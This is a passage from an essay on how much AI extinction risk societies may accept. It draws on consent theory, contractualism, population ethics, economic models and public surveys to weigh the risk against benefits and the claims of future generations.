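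A survey is more useful here than for the other two kinds of consent. If most people refused a bargain after careful thought, it would be hard to claim that any reasonable person would accept it. If most people accepted, that claim would be more plausible. But their acceptance would not show that Ben would accept under the same conditions, and he may be as reasonable as everyone else.

### If everyone had a veto

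The main objection to requiring consent is that it would forbid ordinary activities. Anybody could stop you driving through their town, because you might run them over, and you could stop them heating their house with coal, because the smoke might make you ill. Hansson calls the result "a society of stalemates". Philosophers call this the paralysis problem, and *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* examines two responses to it. One is that a risk violates rights only above some threshold, and the other is that people may infringe the right as long as they pay compensation.

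Compensation doesn't work for extinction, but a risk threshold works better for AI than it does in general. As Nozick saw, nobody has found a principled place to set the threshold. But Hansson reports that the levels usually proposed for when a risk of death becomes a concern are 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000,000, and that proposals above 1 in 10,000 are hard to find. A 1% extinction risk is a hundred times higher than 1 in 10,000. A defender of consent can therefore let people drive and fly and still object to the risks that many experts attribute to AI, without knowing exactly where the threshold is. If the true risk from AI were one in a billion, the objection would be much weaker.

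Hansson gives a more principled reply that explains why driving is acceptable. He argues that everyone has a right not to be put at risk by others, and that the task is to say when something overrides that right. Requiring only that total benefits exceed total risks would let a society put all the danger on a few people for the comfort of the rest. Requiring each risk to benefit the person who bears it would be too strict. Hansson gains from a system in which everyone may drive, even though a stranger's drive across Stockholm does nothing for him. People also trade different risks. For example, one town accepts a factory that makes medicines for its neighbours, who accept a factory that makes the town's paint.

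A system like this could still be unjust. Hansson imagines a society in which one class lives in safety while another does all the dangerous work and is only slightly better off than it would be outside society. He therefore requires that any risk form part of "an equitable social system for risk-taking" that works to the advantage of the person at risk. This removes the individual veto, but someone must still justify exposing each particular person to the risk, as well as justifying the risk in general.

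AI development doesn't meet this standard. Drivers endanger one another, but a farmer in Malawi imposes no extinction risk on an AI company in return for the risk it imposes on him. He might gain from new crops and medicines, but nobody has guaranteed him a share. In *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, Hansson (2018) recommends sorting people by whether they bear the risk, benefit from it or decide about it, and then looking for troubling combinations. With AI, everyone bears the risk, a few people decide, and those few stand to gain far more than most. AI executives would die in the catastrophe too, which gives them a reason to be careful. But they face the same chance of death as the farmer and stand to gain much more, so a risk that looks worthwhile to them may not be worthwhile for him.

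Companies and governments could change some of this by spreading the ownership of AI widely, guaranteeing access to medical advances and giving other countries a say. Surveys could help design such a scheme by showing which terms people in different places consider fair. Respondents can't influence the terms if a poll only lets them accept or reject a finished plan.

### Could each person reasonably object?

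Contractualists make a similar demand for different reasons. In the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's version, an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any set of principles that allowed it. The test doesn't require anyone's actual agreement, and it doesn't let small benefits to many people add up to outweigh a grave loss to one.

Contractualists have to choose whether to compare people's situations before or after a risk plays out. Take a vaccine that protects each child from a 1-in-100 chance of death but has a one-in-a-million chance of killing the child. An ex ante contractualist, such as the philosopher Johann Frick, looks at each child's prospects beforehand. Every child is better off with the vaccine, so nobody can reasonably object. An ex post contractualist considers how people may end up, and in a country with millions of children the vaccine will almost certainly kill somebody,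 who then has a very strong complaint. *The Luckless and the Doomed* (2018) argues that the ex post view remains defensible, but accepts that it seems to prohibit many valuable activities. Endörfer, another contractualist, sees compensating the victims as a likely compromise, but extinction would leave nobody to compensate.

Extinction also removes one common ground for ex post complaints. The child killed by the vaccine can object that the other children live because of a programme that killed her. If AI kills everyone, people may still object to losing their lives, but they can't object that they died for the sake of survivors, because nobody is left to benefit from their deaths.

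The ex ante test is more favourable to AI, provided everyone shares in the gains. The SARA offer of 20 extra years is again an example, if we assume that people care only about how long they live.

| Person | Years left without AI | Years AI would add | Highest extinction risk that leaves them no worse off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20-year-old with access to the treatment | 60 | 20 | 25% |
| 80-year-old with access | 8 | 20 | 71% |
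| 40-year-old with no access | 40 | 0 | 0% |
| 40-year-old with slight access | 40 | 0.4 | 1% |

The person with no access can reasonably reject a 1% risk because it shortens their expected life by almost five months and brings them nothing, even though billions of other people would gain. But a guarantee of about five more months would leave them no worse off, so an ex ante contractualist might allow a much larger risk than the language of consent suggests. Hansson's demand for a fair share is stricter, since he would still object if most people gained decades and some gained months.

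Ex ante contractualists also tend to set aside objections that people do not make on their own behalf. Many of those who refused SARA's offer may have cared about humanity continuing after their own deaths. If that concern counts as an impersonal value, it gives them no personal complaint, and the test leaves out what may be their main reason. A contractualist could reply that a person's own life goes worse if everything they worked for disappears. Surveys that asked people why they refused would at least show which objections the theory has to accommodate, though not which of them are reasonable.

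### The people who die during a delay

Everything so far treats building AI as the act that needs justification. Bostrom responds to the slogan "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" by arguing that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". He adds that the old and the gravely ill have the least time to wait.

An 80-year-old with heart disease might live for decades more if advanced AI arrived next year, but die if her government delayed it for ten years without her consent. If Anna cannot accept an extinction risk on Ben's behalf, it is unclear why the 80% of SARA respondents who supported a ten-year delay can accept an earlier death on this woman's behalf. If everyone had a veto over both courses, neither could go ahead. Hansson admits that actual consent helps little when every option carries risks and each person claims a right to be free of the risks that others prefer.

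The usual reply is that causing a risk differs from failing to remove one. A company that never builds AI has done nothing to the patient who dies of heart disease. Most people accept some distinction of this kind. Thomson thinks it would be wrong to cause one person pain to spare five others a comparable pain, even though there would be less pain in total. People's claims not to be killed seem stronger than their claims to be rescued, especially when the rescue would endanger everyone else.

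This reply applies more easily to a company that decides not to build AI than to a government that forbids it, because someone who holds back a rescuer does more than fail to help. But if the rescuer could reach the drowning man only by driving through a crowd, stopping him would protect the crowd. McCarthy allows proportionate force to prevent people from imposing risks they have no right to impose. A ban on dangerous AI is therefore defensible if building the AI would itself be wrong, but a supporter of the ban needs a separate argument to show that.

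A strict version of the distinction also has absurd results. Mogensen and MacAskill (2021), in *The paralysis argument*, point out that everyday actions have large, unforeseeable long-run effects. A short drive delays other motorists by a few seconds, which changes where they are for the rest of the day and eventually who dies in accidents. If it were nearly always wrong to do something that leads to deaths, we should do as little as possible. One can answer that only foreseeable risks count, and the danger from AI is foreseeable. Mogensen and MacAskill think the most promising response is to accept, in practice, a very demanding duty to do good over the long term. Someone who accepts that duty cannot easily dismiss the patient with heart disease.

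Causing a death is more plausibly some finite amount worse than allowing one. Suppose, generously, that AI's arrival would immediately end all deaths, which now take about 0.8% of humanity each year. If the two kinds of death counted equally, a one-year delay would be justified if it cut the extinction risk by more than about 0.8 percentage points. If causing a death were ten times as bad as allowing one, a cut of about 0.08 points would be enough. The distinction can therefore justify much longer delays than a plain count of lives would, but it can't justify a delay that makes AI no safer.

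A government could also do more for sick people who lose a possible cure because AI is delayed than for the victims of extinction. Nozick thinks that people who ban an unusually dangerous process need not compensate the factory owner who uses it, but that they must compensate someone, such as an epileptic driver, whom they bar from a normal and important activity to protect themselves. A sick person who loses a possible cure is in some ways more like the driver. A government that delayed AI could pay for better care and for medical research that does not need dangerous systems. That would not save everyone who dies during the delay, but it would give them something while they are alive.

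### Surveys as evidence of refusal

If imposing a risk requires everyone's consent, one sincere refusal in a survey is enough to show that consent is missing. Half of the SARA respondents refused a 1% risk of catastrophe even for a very attractive reward. No sample could show that everyone consents, because it leaves out nearly everyone at risk. Even if 95% of the world's population said yes, the other 5%, or 400 million people, would not have consented.

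For those who accept Hansson's or the contractualists' replies, the level of public support is still some evidence. Suppose that support for a policy rose from 30% to 90% once it guaranteed everyone access to new treatments. That would suggest the guarantee had met a widespread complaint, which would make the policy easier to justify to each person. Officials should then look closely at the remaining 10%. They might dislike AI for reasons unrelated to the risk, or they might live in places where nobody believes the treatments will arrive. In the second case they have a strong objection, however large the majority is.

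## People who do not yet exist

Even if all eight billion people alive agreed to a 1% extinction risk, most of those who stand to lose from it might have had no say, because people who are not yet born cannot be polled. At the current rate of about 130 million births a year, more people will be born in the next 65 years than are alive now.

If a government buries nuclear waste carelessly, the waste may poison someone born decades from now, such as a person living in 2150, who would then have an ordinary complaint. After extinction, nobody would be alive in 2150 to complain. Harming someone normally means leaving them worse off than they would otherwise have been, and it is hard to say that of a person who never exists. A survey of living people therefore may not leave out anyone with a claim. Philosophers disagree about this, and the acceptable risk can differ by a factor of more than a million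 depending on which view is adopted.

### Parfit's three outcomes

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He asked whether the step from peace to the 99% war is a greater loss than the step from the 99% war to the total war. He expected most people to say that it is. With today's population, the 99% war would kill 7.9 billion people, and the total war would kill only 80 million more.

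Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was far larger than the difference between peace and the 99% war. Civilisation is a few thousand years old, and the Earth may stay habitable for another billion years. The survivors of the 99% war could rebuild, and nearly all of human history might still lie ahead of them.

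His answer comes naturally to anyone who takes an impersonal view, on which an outcome can be better without being better for any particular person. If each happy life adds value to the world, extinction destroys the value of all the lives that would have followed. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, quote Bostrom's conservative estimate that humanity's future could hold at least 10¹⁶ lives of normal length, more than a million for each person alive today.

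On a person-affecting view, those 10¹⁶ people lose nothing by never living, so a war that kills everyone is worse than one that kills 99% of people only because it kills 80 million more. In an abstract published by Queen's University, the philosopher Owen Clifton repeats a common objection to the impersonal view, which is that we have reason to make people happy but not to create happy people. He adds that total happiness can't explain why losing a utopia would be terrible but losing a dystopia would not, since the dystopia might contain more happiness overall.

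In *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, Beard and Kaczmarek (2019) defend a position in between. They draw on Parfit's late argument that living can be good for a person even though it isn't better for them than never existing. If that is right, possible people might have a claim to exist, but a weaker one than living people's claims to be helped.

Others think extinction is bad for reasons that don't depend on counting the unborn. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), Samuel Scheffler asks readers to imagine learning that they will live to a normal age, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. They would lose no years of life, yet most would be appalled, and work such as cancer research would seem pointless. Scheffler concludes that much of what living people value depends on others coming after them. In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued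 Human Survival*, Mogensen also examines perfectionism, which values human achievement and excellence, and conservatism, which favours keeping the valuable things that already exist.

Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What's wrong with human extinction?*, considers four reasons extinction might be wrong: it would prevent millions of births, end rational life and civilisation, bring pain or death to living people, and cause psychological trauma. As a contractualist, she accepts only the last two, which are harms to living people. The philosopher Émile Torres similarly separates the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct, and argues that only the process is bad. On this view, the end of humanity need not be bad if everyone freely decided not to have children, but an AI system killing eight billion people would be the worst catastrophe possible.

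### From moral view to number

The SARA survey's offer of 20 more years of life shows how much these views matter. Suppose everyone alive has 40 years left and extinction would be immediate.

| What counts | Highest extinction risk worth taking |
|---|---|
| Only the years of people now alive | 33% |
| Those years, plus an attachment to humanity's survival worth 49 times the rest of one's own life | 1% |
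| All 10¹⁶ future lives, if future people would get the extra years anyway | About 1 in 5 million |
| All 10¹⁶ future lives, if taking the risk is the only way anyone will ever get the extra years | 20% |

The 1% comes from the kind of attachment Scheffler describes. Living people have this attachment, so someone who gives no weight to people who do not yet exist can still insist on a strict limit.

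The limit of 1 in 5 million comes from dividing the 160 billion extra years that living people would gain by the 8 × 10¹⁷ years that future people would live, assuming 10¹⁶ future lives of 80 years each. The estimate of 10¹⁶ lives is very uncertain, but even much smaller numbers lower the limit substantially. Counting one future generation of eight billion people lowers it from 33% to 14%, and counting a hundred generations lowers it to 0.25%.

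The last row gives a much higher limit because future people would benefit too. If every life would last 100 years instead of 80, a gamble with an 80% chance of survival breaks even. But this assumes that humanity must take the risk now or lose the technology forever. If researchers could make the same technology safe within fifty years, future people would lose almost nothing by waiting, and the limit would return to about 1 in 5 million. Bostrom made this argument in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), long before his paper on living people's interests. He calculated that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years.

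People who hold these views also disagree about which risks need a limit. Torres would limit the risk of a catastrophe that kills 99% of people almost as strictly as the risk of extinction, because nearly as many people would die. Parfit could accept a much higher chance of that catastrophe if the survivors were likely to recover. A government that asks the public only about extinction has therefore already taken a position on how the two outcomes compare, probably without noticing.

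### When population growth offsets the risk

Jones's simple model leaves out population growth except as part of the discount rate, which has no effect on when society should switch the AI off. Houlden lets the population grow at a yearly rate *n* while the AI is running, perhaps because of better medicine, settlements on other planets or conscious computer programs. The best stopping point is then where

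*u*(*c*) / (*u*′(*c*) × *c*) = *g* / (*δ* − *n*)

This is Jones's rule, except that population growth offsets part of the yearly extinction risk *δ*. With 10% economic growth, a 1% yearly risk and 0.5% population growth, society should run the AI until a year of life is worth 20 times yearly consumption, rather than 10. With γ = 2, that takes 11 years instead of 4.5, and the total extinction risk rises from about 4% to 10%. If the population grows by 1% a year or more, society should never switch the AI off, however large the total risk becomes.

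This happens because the calculation adds up everyone's wellbeing and lets a new person make up for the loss of an existing one. If the population grows by 1% and has a 1% chance of dying out, the expected number of people stays about the same, and people are richer if they survive. On a person-affecting view, new people can't make up for the deaths of existing people, so population growth counts only to the extent that it comes from existing people living longer.

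Jones finds something similar in his second model when he puts more weight on the future. If AI makes everyone infinitely rich and γ is 2, cutting the discount rate (net of births) from 1% to −0.45% lowers the highest one-time risk worth taking from 7.1% to 3.1%. If the discount rate, including deaths, falls to zero, no risk is worth taking. But if AI also halves the death rate, the cut from 1% to −0.45% raises the limit from 30% to 91%.

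The birth rate in Jones's model stays fixed, so fewer deaths make the population grow half a percentage point faster forever, and the total discount rate falls from 0.55% to 0.05%. The future becomes eleven times as valuable, so even a one-in-eleven chance of reaching it is roughly worth taking. Jones shows that the effect doesn't require endless population growth. If the number of births each year stays the same and people live twice as long, the population doubles, and someone who adds up wellbeing without discounting would accept a risk of up to 50%.

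Giving more weight to future people can therefore lower the acceptable extinction risk to nearly zero or raise it above 90%, depending on how AI would change their lives. Again, the case for accepting a 91% risk assumes that AI must be built now or never.

### How much prevention voters would pay for

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, argue that governments can justify spending heavily on prevention without settling how much people who do not yet exist should count. They propose that the United States spend up to $400 billion over ten years on measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters. They judge that this would cut the chance of a catastrophe killing at least five billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points.

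The paper values a 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk at $646 billion, using a low value of $7 million per statistical life and a steep 7% discount rate. About $517 billion of that would go to Americans already alive. If the measures cut the risk by 0.5 points, and the government used its usual value of $11.8 million and a 3% discount rate, the benefits would be more than 20 times the cost. The 0.1-point figure is a judgement that the paper doesn't fully defend, but the programme would still pay for itself if the true figure were somewhat lower.

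Longtermists, who are especially concerned with humanity's distant future, often support measures to reduce extinction risk because extinction would prevent so many future lives. Shulman and Thornley think this argument "overshoots". Followed consistently, it would require the government to build self-sustaining underground colonies, pay researchers to abandon technologies that carry even tiny extinction risks, and cut pensions and medical care to fund these policies. Voters would remove any government that tried to do this. But the argument overshoots only if future lives count as much as present ones. Someone who gives them moderate weight could support stricter safety rules without supporting underground colonies.

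Shulman and Thornley also expect the extra spending to achieve little, because governments would already have funded the best measures and each new measure leaves less risk for the next to remove. For example, in Jones's spending model, counting one future generation as large as the present population raises the best level of safety spending from 15.8% to 29.5% of output, but lowers the remaining extinction risk only from 0.67% to 0.56%. This is partly because spending in his model cannot affect half of the original risk.

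This is a good reason for people with different views of posterity to agree on a safety budget, but it does much less to help them agree on a limit for AI risk. Only about $10 billion of the $400 billion is for AI safety and governance, and once a government has bought the cheap precautions, it may have to delay or give up AI to reduce the risk further. At that point, someone who counts only living people might accept a risk of one in three, while someone who counts every future life might refuse one in a million.

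Shulman and Thornley would have governments weigh the interests of future generations by how much living citizens are willing to pay to help them. If each American were willing to pay $5 a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges where a few survivors of a catastrophe could rebuild civilisation.

### Do ordinary people think extinction is uniquely bad?

Schubert and colleagues tested Parfit's guess about what most people would say. They randomly divided 1,251 British participants into five groups. The first group compared no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people and one that kills everyone. The researchers used 80% instead of Parfit's 99% to make recovery more plausible, and they replaced "peace" and "nuclear war" with more neutral words. Participants ranked the three outcomes, and those who put no catastrophe first and extinction last then said whether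 the gap between the first and second outcomes or the gap between the second and third was greater.

The other four groups got altered versions. In one, the victims were zebras, and in another, the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them. The third group read a reminder that humanity could have a long future if it survived, and the fourth read that this future would be better than today "in every conceivable way". The researchers repeated the experiment with 855 Americans.

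| Version of the question | UK: share who found extinction uniquely bad | US: share who found extinction uniquely bad |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% |
| Sterilisation | 47% | 29% |
| Reminder of the long-term future | 50% | 39% |
| Utopian future | 77% | 67% |

Participants counted as finding extinction "uniquely bad" if they saw a greater difference between 80% of people dying and everyone dying than between nobody dying and 80% dying. As Parfit expected, most participants given the basic version did not find extinction uniquely bad. The zebra result suggests that people think less about the fate of the species when they are thinking about human victims. Chance could explain the difference between the sterilisation and basic versions in the American sample, but the reminder and the utopia had clear effects in both countries. In a separate sample of people whose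 main cause was reducing existential risk, 24 of 28 found extinction uniquely bad without any prompting.

People who give the majority's answer can still care considerably about future people. With today's population, the first gap is 6.4 billion deaths, and the second is 1.6 billion deaths plus the loss of humanity's future. If all deaths are equally bad, someone who finds the first gap greater must think that losing the future is less bad than 4.8 billion deaths. They could still think it as bad as a billion deaths, which would be a good reason to refuse SARA's offer, but they can't think that 10¹⁶ future lives count in full.

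More recent surveys also find that people care about future generations without putting them first. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) found that 66% to 70% of participants in American and Chinese samples thought extinction within about a century would be bad, while 21% to 27% thought it neither good nor bad. Americans' strongest reasons for calling it bad included the loss of human progress, a failure to protect future generations, and the pain of those who would die. Yet when 251 Americans ranked eight social priorities, preventing extinction came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

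Coleman and colleagues also asked how likely extinction this century would have to be for preventing it to become society's highest priority. The median answer was 30% in the United States and 40% in China. These figures measure how people rank extinction against other problems, not how much risk they would tolerate, since a person can find a 1% risk unacceptable and still want the government to deal with hospitals first.

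### Counting posterity twice

When people say how much extinction risk they would accept, many of their answers already reflect some concern for future people. If an economist treats those answers as a measure of how much people value their own lives, and then adds a separate term for future generations, the economist counts that concern twice.

Suppose a respondent values humanity's survival at 49 times the rest of her own life, and therefore accepts an extinction risk of at most 1% in exchange for 20 more years of life. An economist assumes that the total value of 50 (49 for humanity plus 1 for herself) is what she places on her own survival. He then triples it to include one future generation, as Jones does with the value of life in his spending model. This lowers her limit to about 0.33%, even though she had already considered future generations when she said 1%.

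An economist can be right to add future people's interests to the public's answers about risk, because a grandmother's wish for her great-grandchildren to live differs from their own interest in living. Someone with an impersonal view would count both. But they would need to know how much of her answer was about her own life, how much was about her wish for descendants, and how much was her attempt to speak for them, because only the last part duplicates what the economist adds.

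Shulman and Thornley discuss a related objection to counting altruism in cost-benefit analysis. Most people care about the costs others bear as well as the benefits they receive, so if both count, they cancel out. Shulman and Thornley reply that this is no reason to leave out what citizens would pay for refuges, because future people won't have to pay for them. This reply is weaker for a ban on AI, since future people would bear part of the burden by living without the technology.

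Whether to add anything for future people to the public's answers depends on how the answers will be used. If the government treats them as votes on a limit, it should use them unadjusted, since voters may care about whatever they like. If an economist is building a model that counts future people separately, the answers should cover only what living people want for themselves.

Researchers could use Parfit's comparison to separate people's concern for humanity's survival from their concern for people now alive. They could ask one group for the highest acceptable risk of a catastrophe that kills 99% of people, almost certainly including the respondent, but leaves enough survivors to rebuild. They could ask another group the same question about extinction, with the same benefits in return for the risk. If the second group accepted much less risk, the difference would show roughly how much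 additional weight people give to humanity's survival.

### Who could speak for them?

Those who think future people have claims of their own may not want to rely on the altruism of the living. One option is to appoint an official to represent future people, though they can't vote to keep the post in existence. Wales has a Future Generations Commissioner who advises public bodies and reviews their decisions but can't overrule them. Hungary appointed a parliamentary commissioner for future generations in 2008 and merged the office into that of a general ombudsman a few years later.

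Political theorists have proposed proxy votes, such as seats in parliament reserved for representatives of future people, or extra votes that parents cast for their children. Extra votes for parents would help children who are already alive, but it is less clear how many votes the unborn should get. If votes were proportional to numbers, proxies for 10¹⁶ people would outvote the living by more than a million to one, while proxies with a single seat would almost always lose.

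Whatever governments do about the climate, there will probably be people in 2150 who want a liveable planet, so a representative on climate change can mostly avoid asking whether people who never exist lose anything. A representative on extinction risk must answer that question first. Giving that representative a veto on behalf of people who never exist would take a side in the dispute between Parfit and his critics.

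A cheaper option is to ask survey respondents to answer as trustees for everyone who may ever live. In Japan, the economist Tatsuyoshi Saijo and his colleagues have tried something similar in local planning, where residents take the role of people living decades from now. A government could learn from the trustees' answers what people think they owe to future generations. But economists couldn't use those answers to estimate γ, because the respondents wouldn't be describing how much they value their own consumption.

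A good trustee for people who do not yet exist would consider the benefits of advanced AI as well as its risks. People born in 2100 would presumably rather grow up in a world that has cured cancer. Delaying advanced AI by ten years would make little difference to most future generations, but banning it permanently could deprive all of them of better lives. A trustee might therefore refuse almost any risk that waiting could remove and still oppose a permanent ban.

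Imagining what people in 2150 would think of today's decision cannot settle how much extinction risk is acceptable, because if humanity went extinct, nobody would be alive then to regret it. If humanity took a large risk and survived, people in 2150 would probably be glad, especially since many of them would never have been born if history had gone differently. A trustee who considered only the views of people who go on to exist could therefore approve a 90% risk of extinction without objection.

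## Whether only informed preferences should count

Some philosophers and economists think policy should serve what people would want if they understood the issue. On this view, the public's stated tolerance for extinction risk should count only to the extent that it comes from understanding the risk.

Some answers about risk need correcting. In 1997 the psychologist Kimihiko Yamagishi found that people judged a cancer riskier when they read that it killed 1,286 out of every 10,000 people than when they read that it killed 24.14 out of every 100, although the second death rate is almost twice the first. Someone who reads numbers this way might accept a 1-in-100 chance of extinction but refuse a smaller 9-in-1,000 chance, and a government that took both answers literally would serve that person badly.

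### Manifest and true preferences

In *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977), the economist John Harsanyi distinguished manifest preferences from true ones. Manifest preferences are the ones people show in their behaviour, even if they rest on false beliefs, careless reasoning or strong emotion. True preferences are the ones they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and were in a fit state to choose. Harsanyi wanted social policy to satisfy true preferences. Satisfying a manifest preference can fail to help someone, as when a man is handed a glass he reached for without knowing that it contains poison.

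In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), the philosopher Richard Brandt proposed that a desire is rational if it survives after a person repeatedly and vividly brings the relevant facts to mind, without praise or pressure from others. Suppose a woman refuses a 1% extinction risk because she pictures killer robots from a film. Under Brandt's test, she would go over what researchers actually fear and what she stands to gain. If she still refused, her refusal would be rational, even if an economist found it strange.

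In *Well-Being* (1986), James Griffin requires less information and more understanding. He considers a desire informed when it comes from appreciating the nature of its object. Someone who wants to live to 120 needn't know the chemistry of ageing, but should understand what the extra decades would be like. This is more plausible as an account of what is good for people, but harder for officials to apply, because they would have to judge whether someone appreciates a thing or merely knows facts about it.

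### Who does the correcting

Nobody has put a whole population through Brandt's procedure, so anyone who corrects the public's answers has to guess the result. Suppose a respondent would accept an extinction risk of at most 1% for 20 more years of life. Two people could each claim only to have removed her mistakes and still disagree about her true limit. An economist who counts only the respondent's own years of life would put it at 1 in 3, and someone who gives full weight to 10¹⁶ future lives might put it at 1 in 5 million.

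In his 1958 lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty*, Isaiah Berlin warned that once rulers believe they know what people "really" want, they can ignore what those people say and claim to be serving them. Harsanyi's theory removes mistakes, but it also excludes preferences based on sadism, envy, resentment and malice, although a well-informed person might have any of them. Most people would probably agree with him, but this is a moral judgement about which preferences deserve weight.

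Presenting the facts vividly can itself bias people's preferences. A patient who watches a film of an operation may refuse surgery that she needs. People may refuse any risk from AI after dwelling on the death of everyone they love, but accept a large one after dwelling on a child dying of a curable cancer. Whoever chooses the images therefore has a lot of influence over which desires people keep.

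Counting only informed preferences also faces a democratic objection. Officials count the votes people cast, even if those people would have voted differently after reading every manifesto. The preferences people would have if they were better informed may be good evidence of what would benefit them, but people haven't authorised anything through preferences they don't hold. So an economist estimating welfare has more reason to correct people's answers than a government does when it claims to be carrying out their decision.

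A sensible compromise is to correct an answer only when it contains a specific mistake that the respondent would recognise. For example, most people who accept a risk of 1 in 100 but refuse one of 9 in 1,000 would see their mistake once someone pointed out that the second risk is smaller. Someone who refuses a 1% risk because they think nobody has the right to gamble with humanity has made no such mistake.

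### Beliefs and values

Information can change people's beliefs about how likely extinction is and how large the gains would be. It can also change how much risk they think a given gain is worth, but experts have much less authority on that judgement than on the factual questions.

Suppose a company asks Carla and David whether it should launch an AI system that would add 20 years to everyone's life if all went well. Carla would accept up to a 5% chance of extinction for the extra years, but she believes the chance is 10%, so she says no. David would accept up to 1% and believes the chance is 0.1%, so he says yes. Then a panel of experts they both trust puts the risk at 2%, and Carla changes her answer to yes while David changes his to no.

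Carla and David have both deferred completely to the experts about the size of the risk, and they still disagree about how much is acceptable. More research on AI might move the estimate from 2% to 3%, but it would not show whose limit is right.

Beliefs about the gains from AI matter too. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, reports forecasts of the US economy from economists, AI experts, skilled forecasters and 401 members of the public. The public's median forecast was annual growth of 2.4% around 2030 and 2.8% around 2050. These forecasts rose to 3.5% and 4.5% for a scenario in which AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030. The survey ended in February 2026, so expectations may have risen since.

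Even 4.5% growth is less than half the 10% in Jones's main examples. In his second model, with γ = 2, replacing 10% with 4.5% lowers the highest extinction risk worth taking from 4.9% to 2.9%. If AI raised growth only from 2% to 2.8%, the limit would be about 1.3%. A person who refuses a 2% risk may therefore have ordinary values and expect AI to raise growth only modestly. An economist who assumed that this person expected 10% growth would wrongly conclude that they care unusually little about getting richer.

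Correcting people's beliefs about growth requires choosing which experts to follow. For the same scenario of rapid AI progress, Karger and colleagues report median growth forecasts for 2050 of 3.5% from economists and 5.3% from AI experts. These forecasts imply limits on acceptable extinction risk of about 2.1% and 3.4%. Members of the public who deferred to the economists would become more cautious, because the economists expect less growth than the public does.

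The same paper suggests that people can agree on a forecast and still disagree on policy. When they weren't asked to assume a particular pace of AI progress, economists and the public made similar forecasts of growth. But only 13.7% of the economists supported a job guarantee and 37.4% a universal basic income, while the public supported both. Some of this gap may come from different beliefs about how well the policies would work, so it is only suggestive evidence of different values.

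Beliefs and values are not always clearly distinct. In Schubert and colleagues' experiment, a reminder of humanity's long-term future made more people find extinction uniquely bad, though most presumably already knew that humanity might last a long time. The reminder probably changed how much attention they gave to the future, and it is hard to say whether their answers were better informed or simply prompted.

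### How steady are the answers?

In surveys, the amount people say they would pay for a benefit often depends little on its size. In the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked three separate groups how much they would pay for nets to keep migrating birds out of ponds of waste oil. The researchers told the groups that the nets would save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds, and the average answers were $80, $78 and $88 respectively.

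A common explanation is that people picture one bird soaked in oil and pay to relieve the distress this image causes them. Defenders of such surveys reply that this one was poorly designed. The survey also told people that the birds made up "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%" of the population, so respondents may have seen all three numbers as a small share. Still, if researchers asked separate groups whether they would accept an extinction risk of 0.01%, 0.1% or 1%, and half of each group said no, they could not treat any of these figures as the public's limit.

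People also handle small probabilities badly. In 1992 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman estimated from choices between gambles that people typically treat a 1% chance of losing money as if it were about 4%. Overweighting of that size cannot explain why half of the SARA respondents refused a 1% risk of catastrophe, because someone who cared only about living longer should have accepted a 4% risk too. But fear seems to distort probabilities much more. In a 2001 study by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, the typical participant would pay $1 to avoid a 1% chance of losing $20, and $18 to avoid a 99% chance. For a painful electric shock, the amounts were $7 and $10. If people think about extinction as they think about the shock, the percentage in the question will have little effect on their answers.

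Presenting a risk more clearly can help people take its size into account. Phaedra Corso, James Hammitt and John Graham (2001) asked people what they would pay for safer cars, and found that the amounts followed the size of the risk more closely when people saw it as a field of dots. But answers that do not vary with the risk can also come from principle. Someone who thinks nobody has the right to risk human extinction would refuse at 1% and at 0.01%, however the risk was presented. Researchers can tell principle from confusion only by asking people for their reasons.

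After the Exxon Valdez oil spill, the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) needed to know whether surveys could help measure environmental damage. In 1993, a panel led by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow advised the agency that surveys could give courts a starting point, but only under strict conditions. One of the panel's standards was to ask respondents the reasons for their answers.

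| NOAA panel's standard | SARA's question about a 1% risk |
|---|---|
| Offer a specific choice that people can accept or reject | Met |
| Describe accurately what would happen | Partly met: the question names the benefits, but Noetel does not define "catastrophe" |
| Remind people of the alternatives | No reminder reported |
| Ask people why they chose as they did | No reasons for refusing reported |
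| Check that answers vary with what is at stake | Not tested, because the question used only one level of risk |
| Ask what people would pay for protection, not what they would accept for losing it | Not met |

The last standard exists because people usually demand far more to give something up than they would pay to get it. SARA's question about a ten-year delay comes closer to meeting it, since respondents give up a decade of advanced AI for safety. The panel also preferred face-to-face interviews with a random sample, which few pollsters now conduct. Most national polls on AI cannot meet these standards because they offer no trade-off.

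SARA's question is still useful as a first measurement. But the NOAA panel set these standards for disputes about money, and it would be odd to accept weaker evidence when setting a limit on extinction risk.

### Informing people and persuading them

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, a study of a Harvard event in March 2026, shows how quickly people's beliefs can change. The audience heard a 13-minute talk by Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The physicist Greg Kestin then raised counterarguments in a 35-minute conversation, followed by audience questions. Before and after the event, people estimated the chance that AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment if companies develop it largely unimpeded. The median estimate rose from 50% to 70%.

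That jump overstates the change. Respondents chose from seven ranges, and the median moved up by one, from 40–60% to 60–80%. The average rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of respondents did not change their answer. The sample was also small and self-selected. About 180 people chose to attend, and the researchers could match answers from 89. Soares and Kestin wrote the study themselves, and some people may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker.

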